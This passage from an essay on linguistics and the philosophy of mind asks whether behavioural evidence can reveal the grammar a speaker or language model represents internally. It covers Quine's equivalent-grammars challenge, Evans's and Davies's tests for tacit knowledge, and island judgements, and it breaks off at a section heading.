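# Can behaviour show what a system represents internally? The dispute over psychological reality in linguistics and its return in machine learning

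## What it means for a system to represent a structure internally

A theoretical structure is psychologically real if it corresponds to something in the speaker's mind and does not merely describe the speech. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about psychological reality since the 1960s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* traces the argument to Noam Chomsky's claim that every speaker of a language knows its grammar. This knowledge would have to be tacit, since most speakers cannot state the rules. Researchers therefore have to infer what is in a speaker's head from what the speaker says, accepts, misremembers or reads slowly. Researchers who work on artificial neural networks face much the same question about language models, but they can also read and change every number inside the system.

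A line of Groucho Marx's from the film *Animal Crackers* (1930) shows what sort of structure is at stake: "I shot an elephant in my pajamas." No single word in it is ambiguous, yet the sentence has two meanings, because the last three words can go with the shooting or with the elephant. NLTK's *Analyzing Sentence Structure*, a chapter from the handbook of a programming toolkit for language, gives an eight-line grammar that allows both. If the shooter wore the pajamas, the tree is this:

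```
sentence
├── I
└── verb phrase
    ├── verb phrase
    │   ├── shot
    │   └── an elephant
    └── in my pajamas
```

If the elephant wore them, it is this:

```
sentence
├── I
└── verb phrase
    ├── shot
    └── noun phrase
        ├── an
        ├── elephant
        └── in my pajamas
```

A constituent is a group of words that the grammar treats as one unit, so it hangs from a single point in the tree. The usual test is substitution. If a shorter expression can replace a string of words and leave a good sentence, the string is probably a constituent. Replacing "an elephant" with "it" gives "I shot it in my pajamas", which keeps only the first meaning. Replacing "an elephant in my pajamas" with "it" gives "I shot it", which fits the second tree.

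A grammar is a finite set of rules that specifies which strings of words are sentences and how each one divides into constituents. Two grammars can allow the same sentences but divide them differently. The NLTK grammar has a rule that builds a noun phrase directly from "an", "elephant" and "in my pajamas". We can replace that rule with two others, one that joins "elephant" to "in my pajamas" and one that puts "an" in front of the result. The new grammar allows exactly the same sentences, but "elephant in my pajamas" is now a constituent. Grammars that allow the same sentences are extensionally equivalent, and the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of them guides a speaker when both fit the speech.

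Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's internal knowledge of grammar, from performance, the expression of that knowledge in speech (McGinn, *Competence and Performance Multiplied*). A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence has failed in performance but may still know the grammar perfectly well. This makes behaviour harder to interpret, because breaking a rule is not necessarily evidence that the speaker lacks it.

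Behavioural evidence comes from observing how a system responds to inputs, without examining its internal states. It includes errors, response times and acceptability judgements, which are speakers' reports of whether a sentence sounds possible in their language. Internal evidence comes from observing states inside the system, for example through brain recordings, or from altering them.

The internal states of a neural language model are lists of numbers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes how such a model predicts the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The model turns each word of the input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, some of which bring in information from earlier words. The last layer gives a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The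 list that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes, and nobody writes a rule of grammar into them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

Two methods recur in this work. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as which words form a constituent, from the network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change an internal state of the network to see how the output changes.

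Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, prefer the philosophers' narrower sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside it and so drive appropriate behaviour. They also separate a representation's vehicle from its content. In the elephant sentence, the vehicle might be a pattern of activation, and the content would be that "in my pajamas" belongs with "shot". The narrower sense is the one that matters for psychological reality, because in the looser sense every network trivially represents everything it computes.

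### Two procedures with the same outputs

It might seem that enough behaviour would settle what is going on inside. An arithmetical example shows why it may not, even with no noise and unlimited data. The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes it from a 1984 discussion by Owen Flanagan. A computer gives the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The first five results suggest that the machine just repeats its input, and the sixth rules that out. An observer might then propose procedure one:

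(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

For any input from 1 to 5 one of the brackets is zero, so the product vanishes and leaves n. For 6 the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and adding 6 gives 126. The procedure predicts 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 + 7 = 727 for input 7. The observer tries 7 and gets 727, then tries 8 and gets 2528, which is also right. At this point the programmer turns up and explains that the machine really runs procedure two:

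(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + (2n − n)

On input 6, the machine doubles 6 to get 12, subtracts 6 and adds the result to 120. On input 7, it computes 14 along the way and outputs 727. Since 2n − n always equals n, the two procedures give the same output for every input. One more observation could show that the machine doesn't just repeat its input, but no output can show that it doesn't follow procedure one.

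Processes that give the same outputs for the same inputs are weakly equivalent. Strongly equivalent processes also pass through corresponding internal steps. Buller's exact definition requires each intermediate state of one process to have exactly one counterpart in the other. Whenever the first process moves from one state to the next, the second must move between the counterparts of those states. The two procedures fail this test because the state in which the machine holds the number 12 has no counterpart in procedure one.

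Flanagan thought that both descriptions should probably count as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour, since they are functionally equivalent. Buller objected that they are rival hypotheses about what the machine does between input and output, and at most one of them is true. This seems right, at least for anyone who wants to know what happens inside the machine, though someone who only wants to predict the next output has no reason to care which hypothesis is true.

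Preferring the simpler procedure does not help much either, because in this story the simpler one is false. Buller also cites an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1966) which suggests that people searching a memorised list of digits continue to the end even after finding the target, so there is little reason to assume that brains use the most efficient method.

Timing looks more promising. Procedure two needs an extra doubling and an extra subtraction, so on many machines it would run more slowly. But response times are still behavioural evidence, and we can infer the steps from them only with a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects an internal structure to a measurable effect. Here, it is that more steps take more time. Buller points out that the same procedure can run at different speeds on different hardware, and concludes that research on mental procedures has to be done together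 with research on the brain.

The distinction between weak and strong equivalence is now also used in arguments about AI. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks. Richardson and colleagues call it at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. "At most" is fair because the model often still matches people's usual choices after experimenters have removed the task instructions or made them misleading, and its answers can stay the same when small changes of wording alter the task for people. Its outputs therefore match people's only over a certain range of inputs, and any claim of weak equivalence should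 specify that range.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Richardson and colleagues use "strong equivalence" for a match on seven broad features of a process, such as trial and revision, and call the older, stricter notion "hard equivalence". Linguists call two grammars weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings of words, and strongly equivalent if they also assign those strings the same structures. In this report, "weak" and "strong equivalence" always refer to processes and their steps, and "extensionally equivalent" describes grammars that allow the same sentences.

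### From conforming to a rule to containing it

The first elephant tree uses the rule that a verb phrase may consist of a smaller verb phrase and a prepositional phrase. Saying that a speaker or a language model has this rule could mean at least three things.

The weakest is conformity, which is behaving as the rule says, whatever produces the behaviour. Planets conform to the laws of motion, but Pylyshyn (1988), a cognitive scientist broadly on Chomsky's side, observes in his talk *Rules and Representations* that nobody would explain a planet's path by saying the planet consults a representation of those laws. A system can also easily conform to more than one rule. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may conform to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and equally to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. The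 network's answer to a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would rule out one of these rules, but it would not reveal what mechanism inside the network makes the other a good description.

Embodiment is a stronger condition. A system embodies a rule if it has a distinct causal mechanism that corresponds to the rule, even though the rule is not written down anywhere inside it. The philosopher David Pereplyotchik, in The Brains Blog's *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, requires a unique mechanism for every rule of the grammar, one that helps compute all the structures to which that rule applies. Budding gives a simple example of the same idea, which she calls tacit knowledge, following the philosopher Martin Davies. A network completes various prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and various prompts about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin".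 It may have memorised each prompt separately, or it may have one component that all the Eiffel Tower prompts pass through and another for the Brandenburg Gate prompts. The two kinds of network can produce identical outputs, but only the second embodies anything general.

In explicit representation, the strongest of the three, an internal state encodes the rule, and the system's processes read and use that state. Some ordinary software clearly works this way. The parsers in NLTK, which build trees for sentences, store the grammar as text and look up its rules as they run.

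Human vision gives Pylyshyn his best example of a system that gets by without this. The image on the retina is flat, and indefinitely many arrangements of objects in space could have caused it, yet the visual system normally settles on one, and usually the correct one. It behaves as though it assumed that light comes from above, that most of the image is light reflected from surfaces, and that the distance to those surfaces mostly changes gradually. According to Pylyshyn no one actually believes that the early stages of vision use an explicit representation of these assumptions. They are implicit in how the system works, because it tries only interpretations that are compatible with them. (Whether this amounts to embodiment would depend on whether each assumption has a mechanism of its own.)

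Pylyshyn contrasts early vision with Sherlock Holmes's reasoning at a crime scene. Holmes also uses assumptions to go beyond the evidence, but he uses them as beliefs, and his conclusions will change rationally if he learns something new. The assumptions of early vision stay the same whatever the viewer believes, and they play no part in anything else the viewer does.

Between the planets and Holmes, Pylyshyn marks off finer grades according to how much of the written theory is supposed to match something real:

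- Only the output counts. The rules as a group have to account for the observed regularities and judgements, and any other set with the same results would do as well.
- Groups of rules count. The rules of word formation, for example, supply the material on which the rules of pronunciation operate, so the boundary between the groups means something.
- Each rule counts. If a linguist finds a way to replace 40 rules with 30 that have the same results, the new theory describes a physically different system.
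- Each symbol in the rule counts, and so does the arrangement of the symbols. Only this is explicit encoding in Pylyshyn's sense.

He makes the last grade precise with a mapping F from symbols to physical states. For an expression made of two parts, P and Q, the state F[P&Q] must consist of the states F[P] and F[Q] in a fixed physical relation that corresponds to the "&". If P is itself complex, the mapping applies again inside it. For the first elephant tree, the state for the larger verb phrase must contain a state for "shot an elephant" and a state for "in my pajamas", joined however the system joins the parts of a verb phrase. The states need not look like a tree or sit side by side, so long as the mapping preserves the structure.

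### Which evidence bears on which claim

Behavioural evidence is enough to show conformity, provided it covers a wide range of inputs, including ones that a system relying on some other regularity would get wrong.

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence of embodiment. Pylyshyn suggests looking for cases where a person acquires or loses a single rule while the others stay the same, which would make it reasonable to suspect that the rule has a separate mechanism. An intervention tests for embodiment more directly. Changing the component that all the Eiffel Tower prompts share should change the answer to every one of them, whereas in the network that memorised its prompts, changing one stored pair affects only one answer.

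Explicit representation needs an encoding with the right structure and a process that uses it. A successful probe is evidence of the encoding at most, because it shows that an outside observer can recover the structure from the activations, but not whether any later layer does. Barez and colleagues also caution against inferring too much from the presence of information in a network, and one of the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's conditions for calling something a representation is that the system uses it. The test that works for Holmes, changing beliefs and seeing whether the reasoning changes, is not available for sentence structure because, on Pylyshyn's account, a listener's beliefs can't affect the early analysis of a sentence, just as they can't affect early vision.

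Many disputes come from confusing these claims. Some people conclude that a model has the grammar because it reliably prefers grammatical sentences, but that preference shows only conformity. Others find no rule written anywhere in the weights and conclude that the model merely mimics, but they have only denied explicit representation. The two sides may not disagree about anything, and neither has examined embodiment.

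A claim about rules can also be confused with a claim about trees. Pereplyotchik separates the standing rules of a grammar from what he calls mental phrase markers, which are short-lived trees representing the structure of the sentence a person is hearing. A listener could build explicit trees using rules that are merely wired in, and both he and Pylyshyn think people probably work this way. In 1988 Pylyshyn knew of no argument that the rules of language are explicitly encoded, and Pereplyotchik, in The Brains Blog's *Psychosyntax*, still finds no principled grounds for saying so. Pylyshyn does argue that the tree must be available to the system, because certain constraints common to all languages seem impossible to state without it. That inference is open to doubt, because a linguist may need trees to state a regularity even if speakers don't represent them, just as astronomers need laws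 to describe the motion of planets that don't represent those laws. The philosopher Michael Devitt has entertained the view that people understand sentences without representing their syntax at all.

Behaviour is still useful when internal evidence is available. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers usually discover what a component does by altering it and watching the output, and that patterns of error can suggest which mechanism to look for. Pylyshyn insists that a claim about internal structure can be definite before anyone has thought of a way to test it. In his view, two theories may fit all the evidence collected so far and still differ over what has to be true in the speaker's head.

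## Quine's challenge from two grammars that fit the same speech

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, illustrates his question about extensionally equivalent grammars by imagining two schools in Denmark. At one, boys learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that leans heavily on Latin. At the other, they use a streamlined grammar by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that both grammars allow exactly the same infinite set of English sentences, though he admits that the real ones disagree in places. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, even though each grammar guides only half the boys.

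Fitting, in Quine's sense, is just true description, so it amounts to conformity. Guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and Quine allows it only where the speaker knows the rule and can state it. Native speakers of English are the awkward case. Both grammars fit their speech too, but neither guides it, apart from the odd rule left over from school. Chomsky and his followers held that one of the grammars could still be the right one. Quine's challenge to them goes like this:

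1. A grammar fits speakers if it truly describes what they do. It guides them only if it is also among the causes of what they do.
2. Extensionally equivalent grammars fit the same speakers equally well.
3. Native speakers can't state the rules of these grammars, so none of them guides native speakers in the plain sense in which a textbook guides a schoolboy.
4. Chomsky and his followers claim that one grammar is right all the same, because native speakers follow it unconsciously.
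5. That claim makes sense only if it connects with speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances.
6. Dispositions to accept or reject strings of words cannot make the connection, because extensionally equivalent grammars agree about every string.
7. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to say which other dispositions would favour one grammar over another.

Quine accepts part of Chomsky's picture. He thinks it is obvious that speakers build sentences in a roughly treelike way and have not learned each one separately, because their repertoire is infinite. He questions only the further idea that they unconsciously prefer one set of rules to another set that allows the same sentences.

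One objection is that the rival sets of rules might all be so complicated that speakers could hardly have any but the obvious one. Quine answers that linguists could then go on writing the simplest grammar that fits, and talk of unconscious rules would add nothing. It adds something only if several manageable grammars fit the same speech, and then we again need evidence for which one speakers use. The first half of this answer is too quick, because even if only one grammar were manageable, it would be a real discovery that speakers have a mechanism for each of its rules.

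Quine is more convincing about trees. In an example from the philosopher Peter Geach, the string "Plato was bald" occurs inside "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", but it isn't a genuine part of that sentence, which says that Plato's teacher was bald. Linguists have good reason to mark the genuine parts, because rules for building new sentences are easier to state if they can refer to the parts of old ones. Quine calls this a strong argument for putting trees in a grammar, but it would be just as strong if speakers had no preference among grammars.

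### Why the linguist cannot simply ask

Take a sentence made of three pieces, ABC. One grammar divides it into AB and C, and an extensionally equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. On Chomsky's view, one division is right and the other wrong. The obvious way to find out is to ask a speaker whether the real constituents are AB and C.

Quine thinks this is circular. The linguist wants a test of what counts as a real constituent, and the proposed test is to ask the speaker the very question the linguist doesn't yet understand. The speaker will probably answer, and different speakers may even agree, but it would still be unclear what they were agreeing about.

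Quine compares this with the psychologist S. S. Stevens's work on loudness. Stevens asked people to say when one sound was twice as loud as another, and their answers varied with physical volume in a regular way. They might have been estimating physical volume and all making the same error, or reporting similar experiences in words they all understood alike. Or both their experiences and what they meant by "twice as loud" might have differed from person to person, with the differences cancelling out. Quine's difficulty arises even if speakers' judgements are perfectly steady.

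An experimenter can avoid the circle by never using the disputed word. Quine describes researchers in Geneva who tried to find out whether people recognise analytic sentences (roughly, those true by virtue of meaning alone) as a kind. The researchers gave people several untitled lists, one containing only analytic sentences, and asked them to sort further sentences into the lists. The results were at best indecisive, but the design is sound and would also work for constituents. An experimenter could show people an untitled list of strings that a grammar treats as units and see whether they extend the list as the grammar does.

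Quine suggests looking at which transformations and inferences speakers accept. A speaker who turns "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" into "It was an elephant in my pajamas that I shot" has moved the last five words as a block. A speaker who infers from the original sentence that some elephant was in the pajamas has connected those same words in understanding it. If speakers regularly move BC together and never AB, that favours A + BC. It isn't proof, since a linguist could keep the other grouping and make the grammar fit by adding a special rule that moves B and C together, though the rule would have no other use.

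All this assumes that it is legitimate to appeal to dispositions, and Chomsky was dismissive of them. He took them to be probabilities of saying things, and objected that he is no more measurably likely to utter a given English sentence than a given Japanese one. This puzzled Quine, who replied that solubility is a matter of what a substance does in water, not how often it dissolves in general. For a speaker, the relevant circumstance is that someone presents a sentence and asks for a reaction.

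### Whether more evidence answers the challenge

Chomsky replies that linguistics is no worse off here than any other science. Any body of data is compatible with more than one theory, which philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by data. Physicists don't conclude from this that there is no truth about which theory is correct. Besides, extensionally equivalent grammars agree on only one kind of evidence, which strings are sentences. They may still make different predictions about which sentences are ambiguous or how children could learn the language. Chomsky has also argued that if all children start with the same capacity for language, facts about Japanese can count for or against a grammar of English.

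King (2019) reports in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers seem to think this settled the matter, but argues that Chomsky never adequately answered Quine's criticisms.

King has a good case. Chomsky's reply would work against someone who said there is no fact about which grammar a speaker has. Quine took a similar view of translation, where he thought rival schemes could fit all possible behaviour and leave nothing further to be right about. But his 1970 argument about grammar is milder. He grants that inquiry might convince us that one grammar is implicit in speakers' minds, once someone has made the criteria clear, and he had already allowed evidence beyond the acceptance of strings. Quine had therefore conceded Chomsky's point that such evidence exists, and he wanted to know which evidence counts and why.

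Underdetermination also presupposes that we understand the competing theories. Two detectives may lack the evidence to decide whether the butler or the gardener is guilty, but they know what it would mean for either to be guilty. Quine objects that he doesn't know what it would mean for a speaker to follow rules that the speaker cannot state, a problem that more data won't solve.

Quine is especially doubtful about evidence from other languages. Suppose a linguist reports that every language examined so far has subjects and predicates. The linguist has translated these languages into English, and can always point to whatever translates an English subject and call it a subject. Without an independent test for subjects, the universal may be a product of the translation.

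Premise 5 is the weak point in Quine's argument. If it means that a claim about a system's internals is meaningless until someone ties it to behaviour, Buller's arithmetical machine is a counterexample. The machine either passes through the number 12 on its way to 126 or it does not, and no output could reveal which. But Buller's example relies on a programmer who knows what it is for a machine to run one procedure rather than the other. Nobody had written the speaker's program, so nobody had the equivalent knowledge about speakers. Quine was therefore right that Chomsky needed to supply some criterion for which grammar a speaker uses, though wrong to insist that it be behavioural.

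King responds to Quine by following Devitt, who holds that a grammar can describe the structure of sentences without describing the processes by which speakers produce them. This protects linguistics from Quine's challenge, but it does not help settle what is in the speaker's head.

### A language with 100 sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered a criterion in 1981, in reply to Crispin Wright, who had raised a similar challenge about theories of meaning. Evans imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so the language has 100 sentences. If a names John and F means bald, then Fa means that John is bald.

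Here are two theories of what the sentences mean. The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom states that Fa is true just in case John is bald, another that Ga is true just in case he is happy. The word theory has 21 axioms. Ten state whom each name denotes, and ten state what each predicate is true of. The last is a combining axiom: a sentence that couples a name with a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of whoever the name denotes. We can use the axiom for a (it denotes John), the axiom for F (it is true of bald things) and the combining axiom to derive that Fa is true if and only if John is bald.

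This is a harder case than Quine's, because the two theories agree on what every sentence means as well as on which sentences the language contains. Evans deliberately chose a language with only 100 sentences, all of which a speaker could have memorised. The list theory is ruled out for a language like English, because nobody could learn an infinite list.

Evans proposed that having a theory means having one disposition for each expression to which the theory gives its own axiom. For the name a, which refers to John, a speaker has the right disposition if, on hearing a combined with any predicate he or she understands, the speaker judges the sentence true just in case John has the property the predicate expresses. Evans thought it was nearly right to say that a speaker has the word theory if he or she can understand sentences never heard before. But that ability alone doesn't show which theory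 the speaker has, because the list theory also includes an axiom for each of the unheard sentences.

A disposition in this sense has to be more than a regularity, because someone who memorised the 100 sentences one by one would show the same regularities as someone who learned the words. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains that on this proposal, ascribing a disposition means claiming that an underlying state causes the whole pattern of behaviour. The list theory then requires 100 states, each responsible for one sentence. The word theory requires only 20, because each sentence draws on two states and each state helps to explain the speaker's reaction to ten sentences.

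This explains what it would be for a speaker to have one theory and not the other, which Chomsky's reply left out. It also makes predictions about behaviour.

Suppose a speaker has learned five names and five predicates (F, G, H, I and J) and understands all 25 of their combinations. A teacher then explains what Ff and Gf mean, where f is a new name. On the word theory, the speaker already has states for the other three predicates and has just acquired one for f, so they should also understand Hf, If and Jf at first hearing, for a total of 30 sentences. On the list theory, they should understand only 27, and if they understood more, there would be no reason to expect the extra sentences to be these three.

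Suppose the speaker forgets a name or loses it through brain damage. The word theory predicts that the speaker will lose all ten sentences containing that name and keep the other 90. On the list theory, the speaker knows each sentence separately, so this pattern would be a coincidence. If ten of the 100 sentences disappeared at random, the chance that they all shared a word would be about one in 866 billion.

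The experimenter would have to rule out other causes, though. In Evans's diagram of the list theory, ten separate links run from the sentences about John to the speaker's store of knowledge about John. If that store were damaged, the speaker would lose all ten sentences on either theory, so the experimenter would want to check that the speaker still knows who John is.

A third kind of case comes from Davies, who added revision. A speaker thinks that F means bald and then hears Fa and Fb in circumstances that make it plain that F means bearded. On the word theory all ten sentences with F should change their meaning for this speaker. On the list theory only those two should change, which would leave the speaker believing that F means bearded when said of John and Harry but bald when said of anyone else. (Researchers can try something similar on a neural network by training it a little further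 on a few sentences.)

Evans also mentioned experiments on how listeners perceive the structure of what they hear, such as asking them to locate a click in a recorded sentence, but he reported no data of his own. He thought all this evidence could make the list theory extremely implausible without strictly refuting it. The decisive test would be to explain comprehension in terms of the brain and see whether a common state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*.

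Wright objects to that last step. He thinks that patterns of learning and loss would themselves determine which theory of the brain we accepted, so evidence from the brain cannot have more authority than evidence from behaviour. His objection has some merit. A neuroscientist who found a cluster of cells active during all ten sentences about John would still want to know whether damaging it removed only those sentences. But a single recording can reveal a pathway that nobody had suspected from behaviour, so each kind of evidence seems able to correct the other.

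Evans meets Quine's demand on Quine's own terms. A speaker's present reactions to all 100 sentences cannot help us choose between the theories, but changes in those reactions can, and these changes are as observable as anything Quine asked for.

### Where patterns of learning and loss run out

Quine's two grammars both divide sentences into parts, whereas Evans's list theory does not. It is much easier to tell whether there is structure than which structure it is.

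One grammar for the elephant sentence builds "an elephant in my pajamas" with a single rule, and the other uses two, the second of which adds "an". Suppose a speaker has the two-rule grammar and loses either rule. In this small grammar neither rule has any use without the other, so the speaker can no longer hear the sentence as being about an elephant in pajamas, but can still hear it as being about a shooter in pajamas. A speaker with the one-rule grammar who lost that rule would lose the same reading and keep the other.

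The difference would show only if one of the two rules were also used elsewhere. Suppose the language also allowed "elephants in my pajamas", with no "an", and the rule joining the noun to the last three words built this phrase too. Then a speaker could lose the rule for "an" and keep the other. Evans's method therefore works for rules that the language sometimes uses separately, and a linguist has to look for sentences that use one without the other.

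### The five per cent difference

One of Wright's other objections to Evans is that the word theory has 21 axioms, but Evans requires only 20 states. Evans describes understanding a name as already including the ability to combine it correctly with predicates, so no separate state corresponds to the axiom about combination.

Evans's 20 states in fact suit a slightly different theory, which we can call the merged theory. It keeps the ten axioms for names but builds the rule for combining names with predicates into each predicate's axiom. Under its axiom for F, a sentence coupling any name with F is true if and only if whoever the name denotes is bald. Its 20 axioms give each of the 100 sentences the same meaning as the 21-axiom theory does. In the title of his 1987 refinement of Evans, Davies asks whether a 5% difference can matter, meaning the difference between 20 axioms and 21.

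Davies answers that it can, if the extra axiom corresponds to an extra cause. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, calls Davies's account the best then available. In Heal's summary, each proposition of the theory must have a separate element inside the person that causally mediates between what the person starts from and what they conclude. The pattern of causes must also match the pattern of logical dependence in the theory, so if many conclusions depend on one axiom, they must all have a common cause. Philosophers call this the mirror constraint.

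On the word theory, one state should therefore be behind all 100 sentences, in addition to the 20 states for the words, while on the merged theory no state is behind more than ten. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning? (2020)*, a philosopher's blog post on this literature, credits Davies with using the way speakers revise their understanding to tell the two theories apart. To see how that might work, suppose a speaker takes Fa to mean that John is bald now, then learns, only from sentences containing F, that speakers of this language are talking about yesterday. If the speaker has the merged theory, this can change only how they understand the ten sentences with F. If they have the word theory, it may change the state for combining words, and they would then take all 100 sentences to be about yesterday.

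The word theory does not guarantee the larger change, since the speaker might conclude that only F refers to yesterday. A change in all 100 would be good evidence for the word theory, while a change in ten would be consistent with both theories. A speaker could also notice the pattern and consciously apply it to the other predicates, so the experimenter would want to rule that out.

Wright also objects, more radically, that we could keep the list theory and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. The addition is only about causes, so it gives no reason to adopt axioms about what *a* denotes. This objection matters if the aim is to justify a philosophical theory of meaning, but much less for psychological reality, since anyone who accepts the addition has already accepted that the speaker's competence is organised by words.

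Wright also complains that Evans's account of the dispositions is circular, since it explains understanding a name in terms of understanding predicates, and understanding a predicate in terms of understanding names. He grants that this may be harmless as a description of how understanding works, but thinks we should expect a better account of what a disposition is a disposition to do.

Wright's own suggestion uses the example of homing pigeons. We could write a program that works out which way a pigeon should fly from what it can sense in a strange place. We would understand the pigeon once we knew how its body embodies such a program, and Wright sees no reason why each axiom of the program should correspond to exactly one brain state. He admits that we urgently need a clearer account of what it is to embody information. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that this proposal presupposes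 the account of Evans and Davies and so can't replace it. That seems at least partly right, because without a constraint on how the program corresponds to the pigeon's inner states, the pigeon would merely conform to the program, and the mirror constraint is the obvious candidate.

### A shared cause of the wrong kind

Davies himself saw that shared causes are not enough. He imagined a speaker who has the list theory and stores the 100 meanings in a grid of ten rows and ten columns. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive, supplied along the rows and columns. When the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses ten sentences with a word in common, and from the outside appears to have lost that word. The calculation of one in 866 billion does not apply here because the sentences do not disappear independently.

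Davies argues that the grid doesn't qualify because its causal structure is not sensitive to the information stored in it. The nutrients would flow in the same way whatever the cells contained. Revision shows this, because correcting one cell does not change its neighbours. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* replies that revision is just another causal pattern, and asks why there shouldn't be a nutrient story for it too.

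We can try to construct one by adding a device to the grid that, whenever one cell changes, makes the corresponding change in the rest of its row. If the meaning of Fa changes from "John is bald" to "Mary is bald", the device has to write "Mary is happy" into the cell for Ga. But if Fa changes to "John is bearded", it has to leave Ga alone and change the other sentences with F. To do this, it must separate the name's contribution from the predicate's. A mere plumbing system could not do that, so Davies's requirement has more content than the blog post allows.

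The device causes a different problem because it operates only when the speaker learns something. When the speaker hears Fa, he or she still looks up one cell out of 100. So a speaker can use individual words to learn and revise but use the list to understand sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about children, who might need knowledge of grammar to acquire a language and then discard it. Evidence from learning and revision is mainly about the learning mechanism. Evidence from loss is more directly about comprehension, though a nutrient story could also explain it. A speaker who showed all three patterns would be a much stronger case than a speaker who showed only one.

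### Having the structure without having it written down

Even that speaker might contain nothing that looks like a theory. Heal illustrates this by imagining that you could carry a spare heart around and experiment on it. To predict what someone's heart will do after three flights of stairs, you would subject the spare one to the same conditions and watch. Its size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle would each affect a whole class of your predictions. If one of these features changed, the predictions in its class would change together and the rest would stay the same, just as if you had derived them all from a theory with an axiom for each feature. By Davies's definition, you would have tacit knowledge of a theory of hearts simply because you had a heart to experiment on.

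Heal finds this result unwelcome because she is asking whether people predict one another's thoughts by using a theory or by using their own minds as a model, and on Davies's definition the two risk becoming the same thing. The result is useful for the question of psychological reality because it shows that the mirror constraint defines embodiment and nothing stronger, since the spare heart contains no statement about muscle resilience and no process that reads one.

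Evans accepted this about language too. He denied that the states behind a speaker's understanding are beliefs. A rat that was once made ill by a food has a disposition that only leads it to avoid that food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous may avoid it, warn the family, serve it to an enemy, or take a little every day hoping to become immune. The state that corresponds to the axiom for a is like the rat's, because it only helps the speaker to say and understand sentences that contain a. The blog post concludes that we shouldn't call it knowledge of any kind. That may be right, but the speaker's competence would be organised by words whatever we called the state.

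When a speaker learns, loses and revises ten sentences together, the underlying state might be an entry in an inner dictionary, which the speaker's processes look up each time they meet the name "a". It might equally be a connection from the sound of the name to everything the speaker knows about John, with no entry to look up. Evans's and Davies's tests would give the same results for both. The psychologist John Anderson had already proved a general theorem, in 1978, about how different representations can produce the same behaviour. Evans himself noted that we can say a group of phenomena has a common explanation without saying what the explanation is.

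## What intuitive judgements show about the grammar in the head

Evans's tests need a speaker who is learning words or losing them. Most linguists in Chomsky's tradition use something much easier to get. They ask whether a sentence sounds possible, and work back from the pattern of answers to a structure. The linguist Rudolf Botha (1979), in *External Evidence in the Validation of Mentalistic Theories*, takes apart an example that Chomsky had published three years earlier:

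1. A statement: "Violins are easy to play sonatas on."
2. A question about the instruments: "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?"
3. A question about the music: "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?"

Chomsky considers the first two acceptable and the third unacceptable. The two questions contain the same eight words, so neither vocabulary nor length can explain the difference.

Chomsky's explanation begins with the idea that English speakers form a question by moving a phrase such as "what sonatas" to the front. He also supposes that the sentence about violins contains a clause with several parts that nobody pronounces:

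violins are easy [which for PRO to play sonatas on t]

PRO is a silent subject that stands for whoever does the playing. The silent "which" stands for the violins, and has moved to the front of the clause from the position marked t. Once one question word has moved to the front of a clause like this, a second usually can't move out of it, so linguists call the clause an island. That is why "Which sonata do you wonder who played?" sounds bad, although "You wonder who played this sonata" is fine. In sentence 2, "what violins" starts outside the bracketed clause, so it can move freely. In sentence 3, "what sonatas" starts inside the clause and has to move out of the island.

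The inference from judgement to mind then goes like this:

1. Speakers accept "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?" and reject "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?"
2. The best explanation anyone has found is that the bad question moves a phrase out of an island.
3. This explanation needs the clause with its silent parts and a rule that moves phrases.
4. When we accept an explanation, we provisionally accept that the things in it exist.
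5. So, tentatively, the speaker's mind represents the clause and carries out the movement.

The method avoids Quine's circle because nobody has to ask the speaker about clauses or islands. But linguists still have to consider what caused the judgement. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, distinguish acceptability from grammaticality, which is whether the speaker's grammar generates the sentence. Speakers can report only acceptability. "The boat the sailor the dog bit built sank" follows the ordinary rules of English (the dog bit the sailor, who built the boat, which sank), but most people find it unacceptable, and linguists usually attribute this to memory limits. Linguists compare nearly identical sentences to rule out memory limits, strange meanings and awkward words as causes of a judgement.

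### No special class of evidence

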